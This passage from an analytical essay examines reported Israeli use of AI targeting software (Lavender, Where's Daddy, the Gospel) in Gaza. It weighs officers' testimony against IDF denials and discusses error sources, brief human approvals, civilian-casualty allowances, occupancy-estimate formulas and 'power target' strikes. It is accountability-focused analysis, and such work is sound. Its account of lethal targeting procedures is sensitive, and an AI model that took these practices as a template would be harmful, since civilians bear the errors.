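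B. attributed the lower thresholds to superiors who kept shouting for more targets. The demand may have come from the top. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retells a Yedioth Ahronoth story about a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and told him to bring down buildings. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets.

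Ben Daniel's essay is a polemic, and these numbers cover buildings and other sites as well as people. Still, the story and B.'s testimony are consistent with an office whose real objective is the number of targets. Officers could raise that number without changing Lavender.

### Errors that fell on associates

Abraham's sources listed several groups whom Lavender mistakenly marked because their communications resembled those of militants. Most were associates of militants or of Hamas. The last column of the table follows from the officers' statement that their only check on junior targets was to confirm that the target was a man.

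| Person wrongly marked or attacked | Likely reason | Would the check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer or civil defence worker | Similar calls, and in some cases similar people in the training data | Only if she is a woman |
| Relative of a militant | Shared contacts and habits | Only if she is a woman |
| Man with the same name and nickname as a militant | Confusion between two people's records | No |
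| Woman using a militant's old phone | The army still links the phone to him | Yes |
| Son, brother or male stranger using a militant's old phone | The army still links the phone to him | No |

B. said that phones passed on to a son, an older brother or "just a random man" accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. Unlike the others, these errors can occur even when the score is right. If a militant with a score of 95 gives his phone to his brother and moves away, the army has a correct name on its list but may follow the phone and bomb the brother. Checking whether a sample of the people listed belonged to Hamas would not detect this, especially if the phone changed hands after the check.

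The officers checked that each target was a man because the armed groups' military wings have no women, so a woman's voice suggested a mistake. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and dealt with dozens a day. He told Abraham that his only contribution was "a stamp of approval". At 20 seconds per name, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with more than 12,000 hours at 20 minutes per name.

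Checking that a target was male would catch about half the cases in which a militant's old phone had passed to someone else, if those phones were as likely to end up with women as with men. But the check could not distinguish a civilian man from a militant, and nearly all the other mistakes in the table involve civilian men. It did not establish age either. One source said that some of the people marked were minors, since being over 17 "was not a condition".

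More than twenty seconds passed between a score and a bombing. B. said that permission to attack also depended on an estimate of civilian deaths, under limits that officers described as very permissive. If Lavender had marked a civilian by mistake, the estimate would not include that person's death.

### Officers who trusted the statistics

Some of Abraham's witnesses defended this way of working. B. said he had more faith in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Everyone there, himself included, had lost people on 7 October, he said, and "the machine did it coldly". Another officer argued that verifying a target was worth an analyst's time for a senior commander but not for a junior militant. He said there was no time in war to build a case against everyone, so the army had to accept some mistakes and civilian deaths.

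B.'s point about grief is reasonable, since an angry analyst may see a militant in every ambiguous record. Nobody has published an error rate for Israeli analysts working by hand to compare with Lavender's 10%. A model also applies the same rule to everyone, and staff can test it on a sample, which is harder to do with analysts' individual judgements. But the people who lowered the threshold belonged to the same grieving, furious army, and B. himself recalled frustration that the army was not attacking enough.

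The argument about time is weaker because part of the 10% error rate came from not checking targets, rather than from the software itself. An analyst who spent ten minutes on a target might have discovered that he drove an ambulance, or that the phone now belonged to a teenager. The legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target also applies to junior targets. Time pressure can limit what is feasible, but much of the pressure here came from the army's own demand for more targets, and an unimportant target can usually wait.

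### The army's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the account. In a 2024 reply to the Guardian, they described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. They denied using any AI that identifies terrorist operatives "or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". They said their directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. According to the IDF, the army assesses the military advantage and civilian harm for each target individually, not by category, and does not attack if the harm would be excessive. The IDF also said their legal policy on who may be attacked had not changed during the war, and rejected "outright" the claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

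A longer statement, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), says that an analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises existing intelligence, which the army regularly updates and verifies. The IDF say that nobody may target a person solely because he is in the database, that the tool issues no orders and produces no new intelligence, and that it reduces mistakes by giving analysts easier access to what the army already knows.

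Much of the IDF's account can be true alongside much of the officers' testimony. The IDF mainly describe what their directives require, while the officers describe what they did. A database can include a score for each person, and the officers' complaint is that a list of people above a threshold is not a list of confirmed operatives. The two sides contradict each other on whether an analyst had to examine the intelligence behind each name. The IDF say this was required, but the officers say that in the first weeks of the war the army told them to treat Lavender's results almost as an order.

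They also contradict each other on prediction. The army said flatly that it has no system that tries to predict who is a terrorist, but its own officers have given evidence against that denial. According to Human Rights Watch, the 2023 lecture described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that was already in use two years earlier. The army might have meant that no AI makes the final identification, or it might have stopped using the tool, but its denial is hard to reconcile with the lecture. The longer statement, which the IDF last updated on 19 October 2026, does not repeat the denial. In it, the IDF denies only that the tools select targets on their own or serve as the sole basis for a target, and does not mention scores or thresholds.

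### Sceptical readings and the disclosures of 2026

The documentary *NAZA*, by Abraham and Rachel Szor, revived the dispute in September 2026. Its title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. In +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), the directors say they interviewed 24 soldiers, mostly intelligence officers, over three years. They had already published some of the testimony in +972 and elsewhere, so the 24 may include some of the six officers from 2024 and should not all be counted as new witnesses to Lavender.

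The IDF first responded to the film by saying that nobody could verify whether the anonymous interviewees had served in the army at all. Two weeks later, i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026) quoted a military official who said that targeting has seven stages and that the interviewees had all worked in the first. The official may have inferred this from what they said on screen, but unlike the IDF's first response, this objection accepts that they served. In a further rebuttal, reported in Shapiro's *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* (2026), the IDF said that the interviewees were often speculating about planning and approval, which intelligence staff are not responsible for.

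Zlochin (2026) makes the most detailed sceptical case in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*. He argues that intelligence officers produce assessments, and that other people then choose the weapon and the timing or cancel the strike. He adds that around 100 military lawyers were deployed to review attacks from the first hours of the war. He accuses Abraham of presenting the first step as the whole process. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that its witnesses included people who worked in operations and final authorisation.

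Zlochin's objection is a good reason to be cautious about what intelligence officers say about a commander's motives or the final decision to bomb, but it is much weaker against their account of Lavender. The IDF itself says that intelligence analysts decide whether a man is a militant and intelligence officers approve their findings. People in those jobs are well placed to know whether anyone read the file. A lawyer who later asks whether ten civilian deaths would be excessive may never recheck who the target is.

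The testimony is also inconsistent about timing. The officers said the army gave blanket approval to Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and one said everyone it marked went into the tracking software a few weeks later. But another, E., said mass attacks on junior militants took place only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. If E. is right, most of those attacks came before the approval, and Lavender's part in them was smaller than the article suggests. The witnesses may have served in different units or misremembered the dates. The army could resolve much of this by publishing the date of the sample check, a log of the thresholds and a record of how long officers spent on each name, but it has apparently published none of them.

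## Where's Daddy and attacks on family homes

In The New Yorker's *Inside Israel’s Bombing Campaign in Gaza* (2024), Abraham lists four things officers had to establish before bombing a man at home: that he belonged to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, where his house was, how he communicated, and when he had gone inside. Lavender had given the army tens of thousands of names, so officers relied on software for this work too, including a program called Where's Daddy.

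According to Abraham's sources, Israel's surveillance systems could link everyone in Gaza to a family house. Staff copied names from the target lists into tracking programs, which followed thousands of people at once. When a target seemed to have entered his house, the software alerted an officer, who marked the house for bombing. One source called this "broad hunting". B., the senior officer who used Lavender, said the air force would come at 5 a.m. and bomb all the houses his team had marked.

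Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm any other technical detail or document when and where the army used it. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, provides further support. It does not use the name Where's Daddy, but it describes a common method in which software compared a phone's location with its owner's home address. If the two roughly matched, the system recorded the owner's calls, and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to decide whether they had found the right man. Abraham's sources describe a much less thorough check. Both accounts may be right, since at least eight officers told Kingsley that verification varied from unit to unit.

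Claims about the officers' instructions and the number of homes they attacked this way are based on anonymous testimony. In its 2024 reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied any policy of mass killing in homes but did not mention tracking people to their homes.

### Home strikes before 2023

In earlier wars, Abraham's sources said, the army reserved attacks on family homes for senior commanders. Officers considered these attacks especially brutal because they often killed a whole family, and they chose the targets carefully. Kingsley similarly reports that officers approved many earlier strikes in Gaza only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They sometimes accepted a risk to five civilians and rarely to ten or more, though the death toll was sometimes much higher.

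The best-documented early case is the killing of Salah Shehadeh, the head of Hamas's operational branch, on 22 July 2002. An Israeli aircraft dropped a one-ton bomb on the house in Gaza City where he was staying, killing him, his wife, his 15-year-old daughter and another Hamas member. The Israeli government's *Salah Shehadeh-Special Investigatory Commission*, a summary of the official inquiry, puts the civilian death toll at 13. Most of them died in a garage and huts beside the house. Planners had twice called off the operation because the daughter was there, but she was in the house when they went ahead.

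The inquiry, which reported in 2011, called the harm disproportionate in hindsight but found that nobody had foreseen it or committed a crime. It blamed poor intelligence about the neighbouring structures. The security service had spent a long time looking for Shehadeh and only a few days finding out who lived around him. After the long search, officials feared losing him, and more checks might have exposed the operation, so they gave "too much weight" to striking at once and too little to the people nearby. The commission recommended gathering more intelligence about civilians and telling everyone involved what was still unknown.

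The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights' *Israel's Al-Daraj Commission Illustrates Long-Standing Institutionalisation of Impunity* (2011) condemned the inquiry as a way to shield suspects from justice. The Israeli group Yesh Gvul called it a whitewash, according to Friedman's *'Deaths in 2002 Shehadeh killing came from faulty intel'*. Both groups object mainly to the decision not to prosecute. The commission's explanation of how the planning failed is credible, partly because it embarrassed the security services. A similar imbalance appeared in 2023, when the army had software that could follow thousands of targets but usually estimated who was around them with a formula.

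By October 2023 the army was no longer willing to let a commander escape in order to spare his family, as two strikes on Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Islamic Jihad, show. When the army attacked his home in August 2014, officers first telephoned two neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023 the army bombed his siblings' house without warning while he was visiting. His brother told Kingsley that the strike killed al-Najjar and 20 members of his extended family, the youngest two months old.

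### A phone, an address and an hour

Nobody had to see a man enter his house. The alert depended on his phone, and the strike depended on several further assumptions.

A man's phone was used as a proxy for him, even if he had since given it to his brother, and his address as a proxy for his presence. Software that locates a phone by the masts it connects to may place it in the wrong neighbourhood, and six officers told Kingsley that the army's databases of numbers and addresses included outdated entries. Human Rights Watch considers neither mast data nor a phone's GPS accurate enough on its own for a precision attack. Israeli officers could locate a phone's owner more reliably by hacking it, which sometimes let them see how many floors he had climbed and hear who was with him. They seldom had time to do this for junior militants.

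The army also used the alert as a proxy for where the man would be when the bomb fell, often hours later. One of Abraham's sources described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., after he had moved his family to another house. Two other families with children were still inside. Three sources had witnessed the army bomb a family home when the target was not there, and one said this had happened to him "many times". Kingsley reports a similar strike in November 2023 on a money changer connected to Islamic Jihad, seven hours after officers had last checked his location. It killed two women, and he survived because he had left.

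Small errors add up when a strike depends on several uncertain steps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance that the marked man is a militant, a 90% chance that he still has the phone, a 90% chance that the phone is in the house, and an 80% chance that he is still there when the bomb lands. If the errors are independent, only about 58 of every 100 strikes kill a militant whom the army meant to kill. If each strike also kills ten other people, about 17 of them die for each such militant, although the estimate for each strike is ten. The same problem affects any per-strike limit on civilian deaths, because strikes that miss their target also kill people.

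Ease of location also replaced military value as a basis for choosing targets. Home tracking may have favoured the militants who were doing the least fighting, because a man who sleeps at home is easy to find, while one who stays in a tunnel with his unit may never set off an alert. One source nicknamed the junior men "garbage targets" and was surprised that the army would bomb a house to kill such an unimportant soldier.

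The number of attacks mattered in its own right. An officer told Abraham that he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Another said the government wanted to tell the public it had killed a very high number of Hamas operatives. But the army had stopped checking whether strikes on junior targets had killed the right man, so the office could count destroyed houses accurately without knowing how many militants it had killed. According to an intelligence officer, the air force reported whether the building had blown up, and staff moved on.

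### How many civilians an officer could put at risk

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, Israel's military leadership issued an order allowing mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. Kingsley and colleagues at the New York Times verified the orders with officers who knew their content, which makes this the best-supported of the reported allowances. A senior officer explained that the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat and also feared an invasion from Lebanon.

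One of Abraham's sources said the limit for junior militants was 20, and another said 15. The sources agree with Kingsley that the limits changed, as the table shows.

| Period | Reported limit on expected civilian deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Gaza wars | Often none, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more | Kingsley |
| From 7 October 2023 | 20 per strike | Kingsley |
| First week of the war | 15 for a junior militant, with little real counting | B., in Abraham |
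| After the first week | 5 for a junior militant, then higher again | B., in Abraham |
| From 5 November 2023 | 10 for a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry, unless officers had special permission | Kingsley |
| By late January 2024 | 10 in nearly all cases without special permission, except for the most senior commanders | Kingsley |

The numbers were far higher for senior commanders. B. said that officers expected to kill more than 100 civilians when they attacked Wisam Farhat, a battalion commander, on 2 December 2023. Another source said that the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, in October, although it knew only his approximate location. Four officers told Kingsley that the army occasionally permitted strikes endangering more than 100 civilians if senior generals or politicians approved.

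An order of 8 October also capped the total number of civilians that strikes could endanger at 500 a day. Military officials called the cap a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might have read it as a quota to fill. The army removed it two days later, after which officers had no daily limit as long as each strike endangered fewer than 20 civilians.

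Within these limits, the choice of bomb affected how many people died. Three of Abraham's sources said the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save the expensive ones. The army would not attack a junior man in a tower block, because killing only the people on his floor required a costlier bomb. If he lived in a building with a few storeys, the army could destroy all of it. Two officers told Kingsley that by November the air force was running short of the kits that turn unguided bombs into guided ones. Guided bombs can also kill neighbours. The one that killed the al-Najjar family weighed a ton and flattened a three-storey building.

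In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF called unguided bombs standard weapons in developed armies and said that aircraft systems calculate a precise release point for them. It also said that a clear majority of its munitions were guided. This is compatible with the officers' account, which concerns only junior militants.

The dispute over the allowances is sharper. The IDF say they assess each target individually, but Abraham's sources say the same number applied to every suspected junior militant, without case-by-case examination. A., an officer in a targeting room, said proportionality "did not exist" in practice. In its 2006 ruling on targeted killings, Israel's High Court required a "meticulous examination of every case", as quoted in JURIST's *Israel high court rules some targeted killings legal* (2006). A fixed allowance could meet that standard if officers treated it only as an upper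 limit and still examined each strike, but A. describes officers who treated it as permission to strike.

The army later acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October. It said its forces had consistently followed the law and that the war was hardly comparable to others, given the scale of Hamas's attack, its tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians. Abraham's sources partly agreed that Hamas hid among civilians, but several said that in strikes on men marked as targets, the army routinely bombed houses from which nobody was fighting.

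### Estimating who was at home

A casualty limit protects people only if officers count them. In earlier wars, intelligence staff spent a long time establishing who was inside a house. In 2023, 17 soldiers and officials told Kingsley, officers routinely used a simple model instead. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels to estimate what share of residents had stayed. Officers then assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. If *R* people lived in a house before the war and a fraction *d* of the sector's residents had left, the estimate was

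*R* × (1 − *d*).

A house with ten residents in a half-empty sector therefore counted as five people. The result was not always a whole number.

Even when the total for a sector is correct, the estimates for single houses can be dangerously wrong, because frightened people gather together. For example, a sector might have ten houses with ten residents each. If half of the 100 people flee and the other 50 crowd into the two sturdiest houses, 25 in each, a model that assigns five people to every house still gives the correct total. Under a limit of 15, an officer could approve strikes on all ten houses, including the two that a head count would have ruled out.

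Something similar happened to the Malaka family on the edge of Gaza City. Sixteen of them lived in their house before the war, and dozens of relatives had since moved in. When a strike hit the house on 16 November 2023, 52 people were inside and the surrounding neighbourhood was largely empty. If 80% of the neighbours had left, the formula would have given an estimate of 3.2 people in the house. Phone service had failed across Gaza several hours before the strike, so even tracing the residents' phones might have suggested that the house was empty. Two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. The army said it was aiming at a tunnel, so this was not a case of tracking a militant home.

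The underlying records may have been old as well. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of the army's evacuation website. The data covered the same number of blocks, and its population figures matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not establish for certain what the army used the data for.

American special operations commanders raised concerns about the model from November, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use drones to look for civilians. Internal assessments recorded little or no response for at least several weeks. The army rarely counted the dead after strikes, according to 11 officers, so it had almost no way to learn how wrong its estimates were. In its statement to the Times, the army did not address questions about the model.

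### Whether the system rewarded the presence of families

Democracy Now!, an American news programme, said Where's Daddy was "purposely designed" to help Israel target people at home at night with their families. The name, a child's question about a father, suggests the same purpose, as does A.'s account. He said the army bombed militants at home "as a first option", that a family's home is much easier to bomb, and that "the system is built to look for them in these situations."

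The description could mean that the army wanted the families there, that it did not care whether they were there, or that it wanted to strike when a man was easiest to find, which was also when his family was with him. These interpretations have different implications for how officers would treat a full house and an empty one.

| Reading | What officers would do | What the testimony contains |
|---|---|---|
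| Families sought | Prefer the full house, even if the man were just as easy to hit alone | No officer describes this preference |
| Families ignored | Treat the two houses alike | B. says officers hardly counted people in the first week, and later limits ruled out some full houses |
| Families present at the easiest moment | Attack at home because tracking works there | A. and other sources give this as the reason |

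The testimony best supports the last reading, combined with indifference to the family as long as expected casualties stayed within the allowance. A marked man who lived alone would have set off the same alert as a father of six, and his house would have passed the casualty check more easily. B. described relatives as an obstacle to a strike, recalling that when the limit fell to five, "if the whole family was home, we couldn't bomb it". Officers also often did not know who was inside, which would have made it hard to select full houses deliberately.

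In the reported procedure, neither the alert nor the approval rewarded the presence of a family. Men going home raised the number of strikes, and most of them went home to families. In the earlier formula, *S* = *V* − *λH*, the penalty *λ* was close to zero until the expected deaths reached the limit, and there is no sign that it was negative.

Some of the testimony suggests a harsher motive. D., an intelligence officer, thought the policy so permissive that it had "an element of revenge", though he said nobody explicitly told staff that revenge was the goal. A. also spoke of revenge when describing the mood in the army. Revenge could have led commanders to set the allowances so high without leading officers to prefer houses with more children in them. But the intelligence staff's testimony cannot rule out that someone above them welcomed the deaths.

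Indifference to whether the family dies is a weak defence, because everyone involved could foresee that a man at home at night would be with his relatives. The law allows an attack on a genuine fighter at home, as Human Rights Watch accepts, but his family's expected deaths still count in full when judging whether the attack is proportionate. The army's best argument is that it may be unable to identify militants who hide in tunnels and wear no uniform anywhere but at home. This argument is more persuasive for a brigade commander than for a junior militant whose death would make little military difference.

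Casualty records show that many families died together. Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis* found that more than nine in ten of the women and children killed in October 2023 died in residential buildings. When civilians died alongside relatives, an average of at least 15 family members died together. The Associated Press' *Investigation identifies entire Palestinian families killed by Israeli strikes in Gaza* (2024) found at least 60 families that each lost 25 or more people in bombings between October and December 2023. These figures include deaths from strikes on tunnels, buildings and senior commanders, so they do not measure how many people died because of home tracking.

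The UN Human Rights Office's *Six-month update report on the human rights situation in Gaza* (2024) covers November 2023 to April 2024. About 80% of the deaths the office had verified occurred in residential buildings or similar housing, and 44% of those victims were children and 26% women. The office described attacks "killing evenly across the population" and an "apparent indifference" to civilian deaths. The share of deaths in housing may be somewhat too high. The Gulf News article *UN: 70% of deaths in Gaza are women and children* quotes the report's caution that counting only deaths confirmed by at least three independent sources could partly explain the high share.

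*Airwars finds Israel killed over 5000 civilians in Gaza in October 2023* (DeCamp, 2024) reports that Airwars examined 606 incidents in the first 25 days and found at least 5,139 dead civilians but only 32 to 60 dead militants, or at least 85 civilians for each militant. This ratio does not describe the whole air campaign, because the sample leaves out strikes that harmed no civilians, and witnesses may not know or say that a dead man was a fighter. The ratio is also far above the allowance of 20, but the allowance limited the deaths that officers expected in a single strike. Officers often did not check afterwards how many people had died or whether the militant was among them.

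## The Gospel and attacks meant to put pressure on civilians

When officers bombed a militant at home, they treated the harm to his family as a side effect, if they considered it at all. Israeli intelligence sources have described another kind of strike, meant mainly to affect civilians. These strikes hit what the army calls "power targets" (*matarot otzem* in Hebrew), which include residential towers, banks, universities and government offices. The sources said the army destroyed them so that Gazans would press Hamas to stop fighting.

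Reports on these strikes often mention the Gospel (*Habsora*), software that recommends buildings and other targets for attack. The main source on both the strikes and the software is +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation with Local Call that draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. The army was bombing power targets years before the first public mention of the Gospel, so the practice did not begin with the software, though the software may have made it much easier.

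### Half a floor

The sources divided the air force's targets in Gaza roughly into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the sources said about the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical targets | Armed cells, weapons stores, rocket launchers, headquarters | These are standard military targets |
| Underground targets | Tunnels, including those beneath homes | Homes above or near a tunnel may collapse |
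| Power targets | Residential towers, universities, banks, government offices | Harm to Palestinian society is supposed to put "civil pressure" on Hamas |
| Operatives' homes | Private houses and flats | The aim is to kill one resident suspected of belonging to Hamas or Islamic Jihad |

Human Rights Watch describes these as categories that the Gospel identifies, which would mean that someone built the idea of a power target into the software. But Human Rights Watch relies on media reports here, and +972 Magazine applies the categories to all air targets, however the army found them. People may have used the "power target" label only in their own planning.

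On 11 October 2023 the army said it had attacked 2,687 targets in the first five days of the war. It classed 1,329 of them, about half, as power targets. In the 11-day war of May 2021 it had attacked nine power targets, all of them high-rises. The increase from nine to 1,329 suggests that the army had widened the category or changed how it counted, especially as 494 of the 1,329 were in two neighbourhoods. The sources' statements about a few towers in earlier wars may therefore not apply to every power target in 2023.

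Most of the testimony about the purpose of these strikes comes from people who worked on them in those earlier wars. One said that officers asked for high-rises with "half a floor that can be attributed to Hamas", such as a spokesperson's office or a place where members met. The source understood the half floor to be an excuse for widespread destruction, and said the army would not admit this because people would see it as terrorism. Another said that the army never hit a high-rise without something it could define as a military target, but that in most cases the military value did not justify bringing down a whole building with six planes and several tons of bombs.

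### The Dahiya doctrine

+972 Magazine traces power targets to the Dahiya doctrine, which takes its name from a Beirut suburb that Israel bombed heavily in its 2006 war with Hezbollah. Gadi Eizenkot, later the army's chief of staff, developed the doctrine for wars against groups such as Hezbollah and Hamas. As the magazine summarises it, Israel should respond to such groups with disproportionate force against civilian and government infrastructure. The destruction is meant to deter future attacks and lead the population to demand that the group stop fighting. Both are indirect effects that depend on how people react to it.

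The clearest official statement of this aim in Gaza dates from 2014. In the last four days of that year's war, the Israeli army bombed four large buildings, including three residential blocks in Gaza City. Israel's security establishment said the strikes were meant to show Gazans that "nothing is immune anymore" and to press Hamas to accept a ceasefire. This explanation is better evidence of purpose than anonymous testimony because it came from officials themselves. Amnesty International concluded that the army had destroyed the buildings deliberately and without military justification.

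The nine high-rises struck in 2021 included the al-Jalaa Tower, which housed the Associated Press and Al Jazeera. The army called it a Hamas military target, while +972 Magazine's sources called it a power target. According to one security source, the army wanted to put pressure on Hamas and also to give the Israeli public "a victory image". If the source is right, the strikes could achieve the second aim whether or not they changed anything in Gaza.

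In these earlier strikes, the army's rules required it to empty the buildings first. This took two to three hours of phone calls, warning missiles and drone checks, and the people who prepared the targets assumed that nobody would die. In October 2023 the army often did not do this. The magazine found at least two residential high-rises the army had destroyed without warning. One was the 12-storey al-Taj building in Gaza City, where residents said the strike on 25 October buried about 120 people. The magazine assumes that these were power targets, but the army did not answer its questions about specific strikes. It said only that it had given warnings in various ways, including more than 25,000 live phone calls.

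The old procedure would have been very hard to follow with so many targets. If all 1,329 power targets had been occupied buildings and each had taken two hours to evacuate, the army would have had to run about 22 evacuations at once, day and night, for five days.

### What the software added

*Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) reports that the Gospel comes from Unit 8200 and that one of its earliest public mentions was an innovation award in 2020. Tal Mimran, a lecturer at the Hebrew University who has worked for the Israeli government on targeting, told Brumfiel that other programs gather and classify intelligence, and the Gospel then recommends a target to an analyst. The army said in a post on 2 November 2023 that the analyst decides whether to pass the target on to soldiers in the field. Nobody outside the army knows exactly which data the Gospel uses.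 Human Rights Watch thinks it probably learns from positive and unlabelled examples, as Lavender appears to.

The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a group that promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel, studied the use of the Gospel in 2021. Brumfiel reports that the institute found an early version had been trained on plenty of examples of targets but lacked examples of candidates that analysts had rejected, because the army had not kept them. If analysts had repeatedly dismissed towers whose only link to Hamas was a tenant who had moved out, the software would not have learned from those decisions and might have kept proposing similar towers. The institute's Blaise Misztal hoped that the army had since fixed this gap in the training data.

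Software designed to put pressure on civilians would need some way to represent that pressure, for example by scoring a building higher if it had more residents or was visible across the city. None of the sources describes such a feature. They describe officers who wanted to bring down tall buildings and needed a link to Hamas for each one. A search tool can supply that link without any information about why they want it.

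Such a tool would also tend to pick out tall buildings by itself. Imagine a city where records connect 2% of flats to Hamas, scattered at random. The chance that a building with *n* flats contains at least one connected flat is

1 − 0.98*ⁿ*.

The chance that a building has at least one link is 2% for a single house, 18% for a block of 10 flats, 64% for a tower of 50 and 87% for a tower of 100. A search for any building with a link would therefore return most of the large towers and very few of the houses, even if nobody had designed it to prefer tall buildings or those with many residents. One former intelligence official made a similar point to +972 Magazine, saying that every building in Gaza had something of Hamas in it, so anyone who wanted to turn a high-rise into a target could. A score based on the share of the building that Hamas used would treat the towers differently, because one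 link in a tower of 100 flats would be a share of only 1%.

The requirement for a link may once have limited these attacks, because somebody had to find the half floor that provided it. If that took an analyst a week, the army could justify about 50 towers a year per analyst. If software can do it in a minute, the requirement still applies but hardly limits the attacks. The software's most plausible contribution was therefore to supply reasons that looked lawful for a choice people had already made, though nobody has shown how many of the 1,329 power targets came from it.

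People also decide how much of a building to destroy. A security source said that in 2021 the army sometimes found something related to Hamas in a high-rise and could have hit it with a more accurate weapon, but "knocked down a high-rise for the sake of knocking down a high-rise". Officers who choose the more destructive of two equally effective attacks probably want the extra destruction, as in the earlier choice between the sister's flat and the empty road. The source is anonymous, and some of these choices may have had technical reasons, but this statement is the most direct evidence of that preference in the public accounts.

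### Staff judged by the number of targets

In 2019 the army set up a Targets Administrative Division with hundreds of soldiers to produce targets with the help of AI. A source who worked there told +972 Magazine that staff prepared targets automatically from a checklist, had no time to examine them in depth, and felt they were judged by how many they produced. Judging staff by the number of targets gives them as much credit for half a floor in a tower as for a rocket store, though the half floor may be much easier to find.

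*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) describes an older version of the problem. Parts of the US military in Vietnam measured success by the number of enemy dead, and a dead villager could be counted as a dead insurgent. In 1970 the Army's general counsel examined whether this measure led troops to inflate the count by breaking the rules of engagement, and found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation.

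The best-known claim about the new division's output comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, who said in 2023 that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war "the machine" produced 100 a day. According to Business Insider, the army would attack half of them. Taken literally, his figures imply a 730-fold increase in target production. Kochavi had earlier made a smaller claim, reported by JNS, that the army now identified as many targets in a month or two as it used to in a year, a six- to twelvefold increase.

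Given the army's record in earlier wars, the larger claim seems to compare unlike things. The table uses the totals from +972 Magazine.

| War or period | Targets attacked | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| First 5 days of the 2023 war | 2,687 | 5 | 537 |
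| First 35 days of the 2023 war | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

At 50 targets a year, the army would have needed 68 years to prepare those it attacked in 2008–09. Mimran told Brumfiel that a group of 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, so Kochavi may have been comparing one such group with the whole new division. Mimran said the Gospel and related systems produced about 200 targets in 10 to 12 days, or 17 to 20 a day. This matches press reports that the Gospel identified about 200 of the 1,500 targets attacked in 2021. That rate is at least 50 times faster than one team of officers, but well short of 100 a day.

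The army attacked only about two to four times as many targets per day in the first 35 days of the 2023 war as in the earlier wars. The more important change may have been that it no longer ran out of targets. Sources who served in the earlier wars said the army had no targets of military value left after 10 days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014. Running out gives commanders a reason to stop bombing. In 2023 a senior official told an Israeli newspaper that the army could, for the first time, produce targets faster than it attacked them.

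This advantage probably mattered from the start of the war. Even at Kochavi's rate, the division would have produced only 500 new targets in the first five days, so most of the 2,687 were probably already on file. But the army also changed its rules, for instance by marking the homes of junior militants, which would have lengthened the list even without new software. The public figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

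### The army's defence and the ban on terror

The army told +972 Magazine that it attacks military targets and not civilians, and that Hamas puts its members and equipment among civilians, whom it uses as human shields. Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, said that every strike in the first days had a legitimate military target, but he also said that the air force had attacked whole neighbourhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner". The army's spokesperson listed headquarters and other assets that armed groups kept inside residential buildings. Some of the sources agreed that Hamas deliberately endangers civilians.

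The army and its critics therefore agree that most power targets had some connection to Hamas. But a connection does not by itself make a building a military objective. A room from which Hamas directs rocket fire contributes to its military action, while a press office may not. Even if half a floor qualifies, planners have to weigh the damage to the rest of the building. In a 12-storey tower with four flats on each floor, half a floor is two flats, so destroying the tower also destroys 46 homes. The hope that the families made homeless will turn against Hamas does not count as a military advantage, and if Hamas can move the office next door by the evening, it is hard to see what other advantage could justify the attack.

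The ban on terrorising civilians applies only if terror is the primary purpose of the violence. One source said that bringing down high-rises "scares the population", and another spoke of creating a shock. These statements and the official explanation of the 2014 strikes are substantial evidence that fear was part of the plan. The army could answer that the fear was a side effect or that, since it emptied the buildings first, it meant to cause an expensive loss rather than terror. These answers are persuasive only if the military gain alone justified the attack, and two of the sources said it usually did not.

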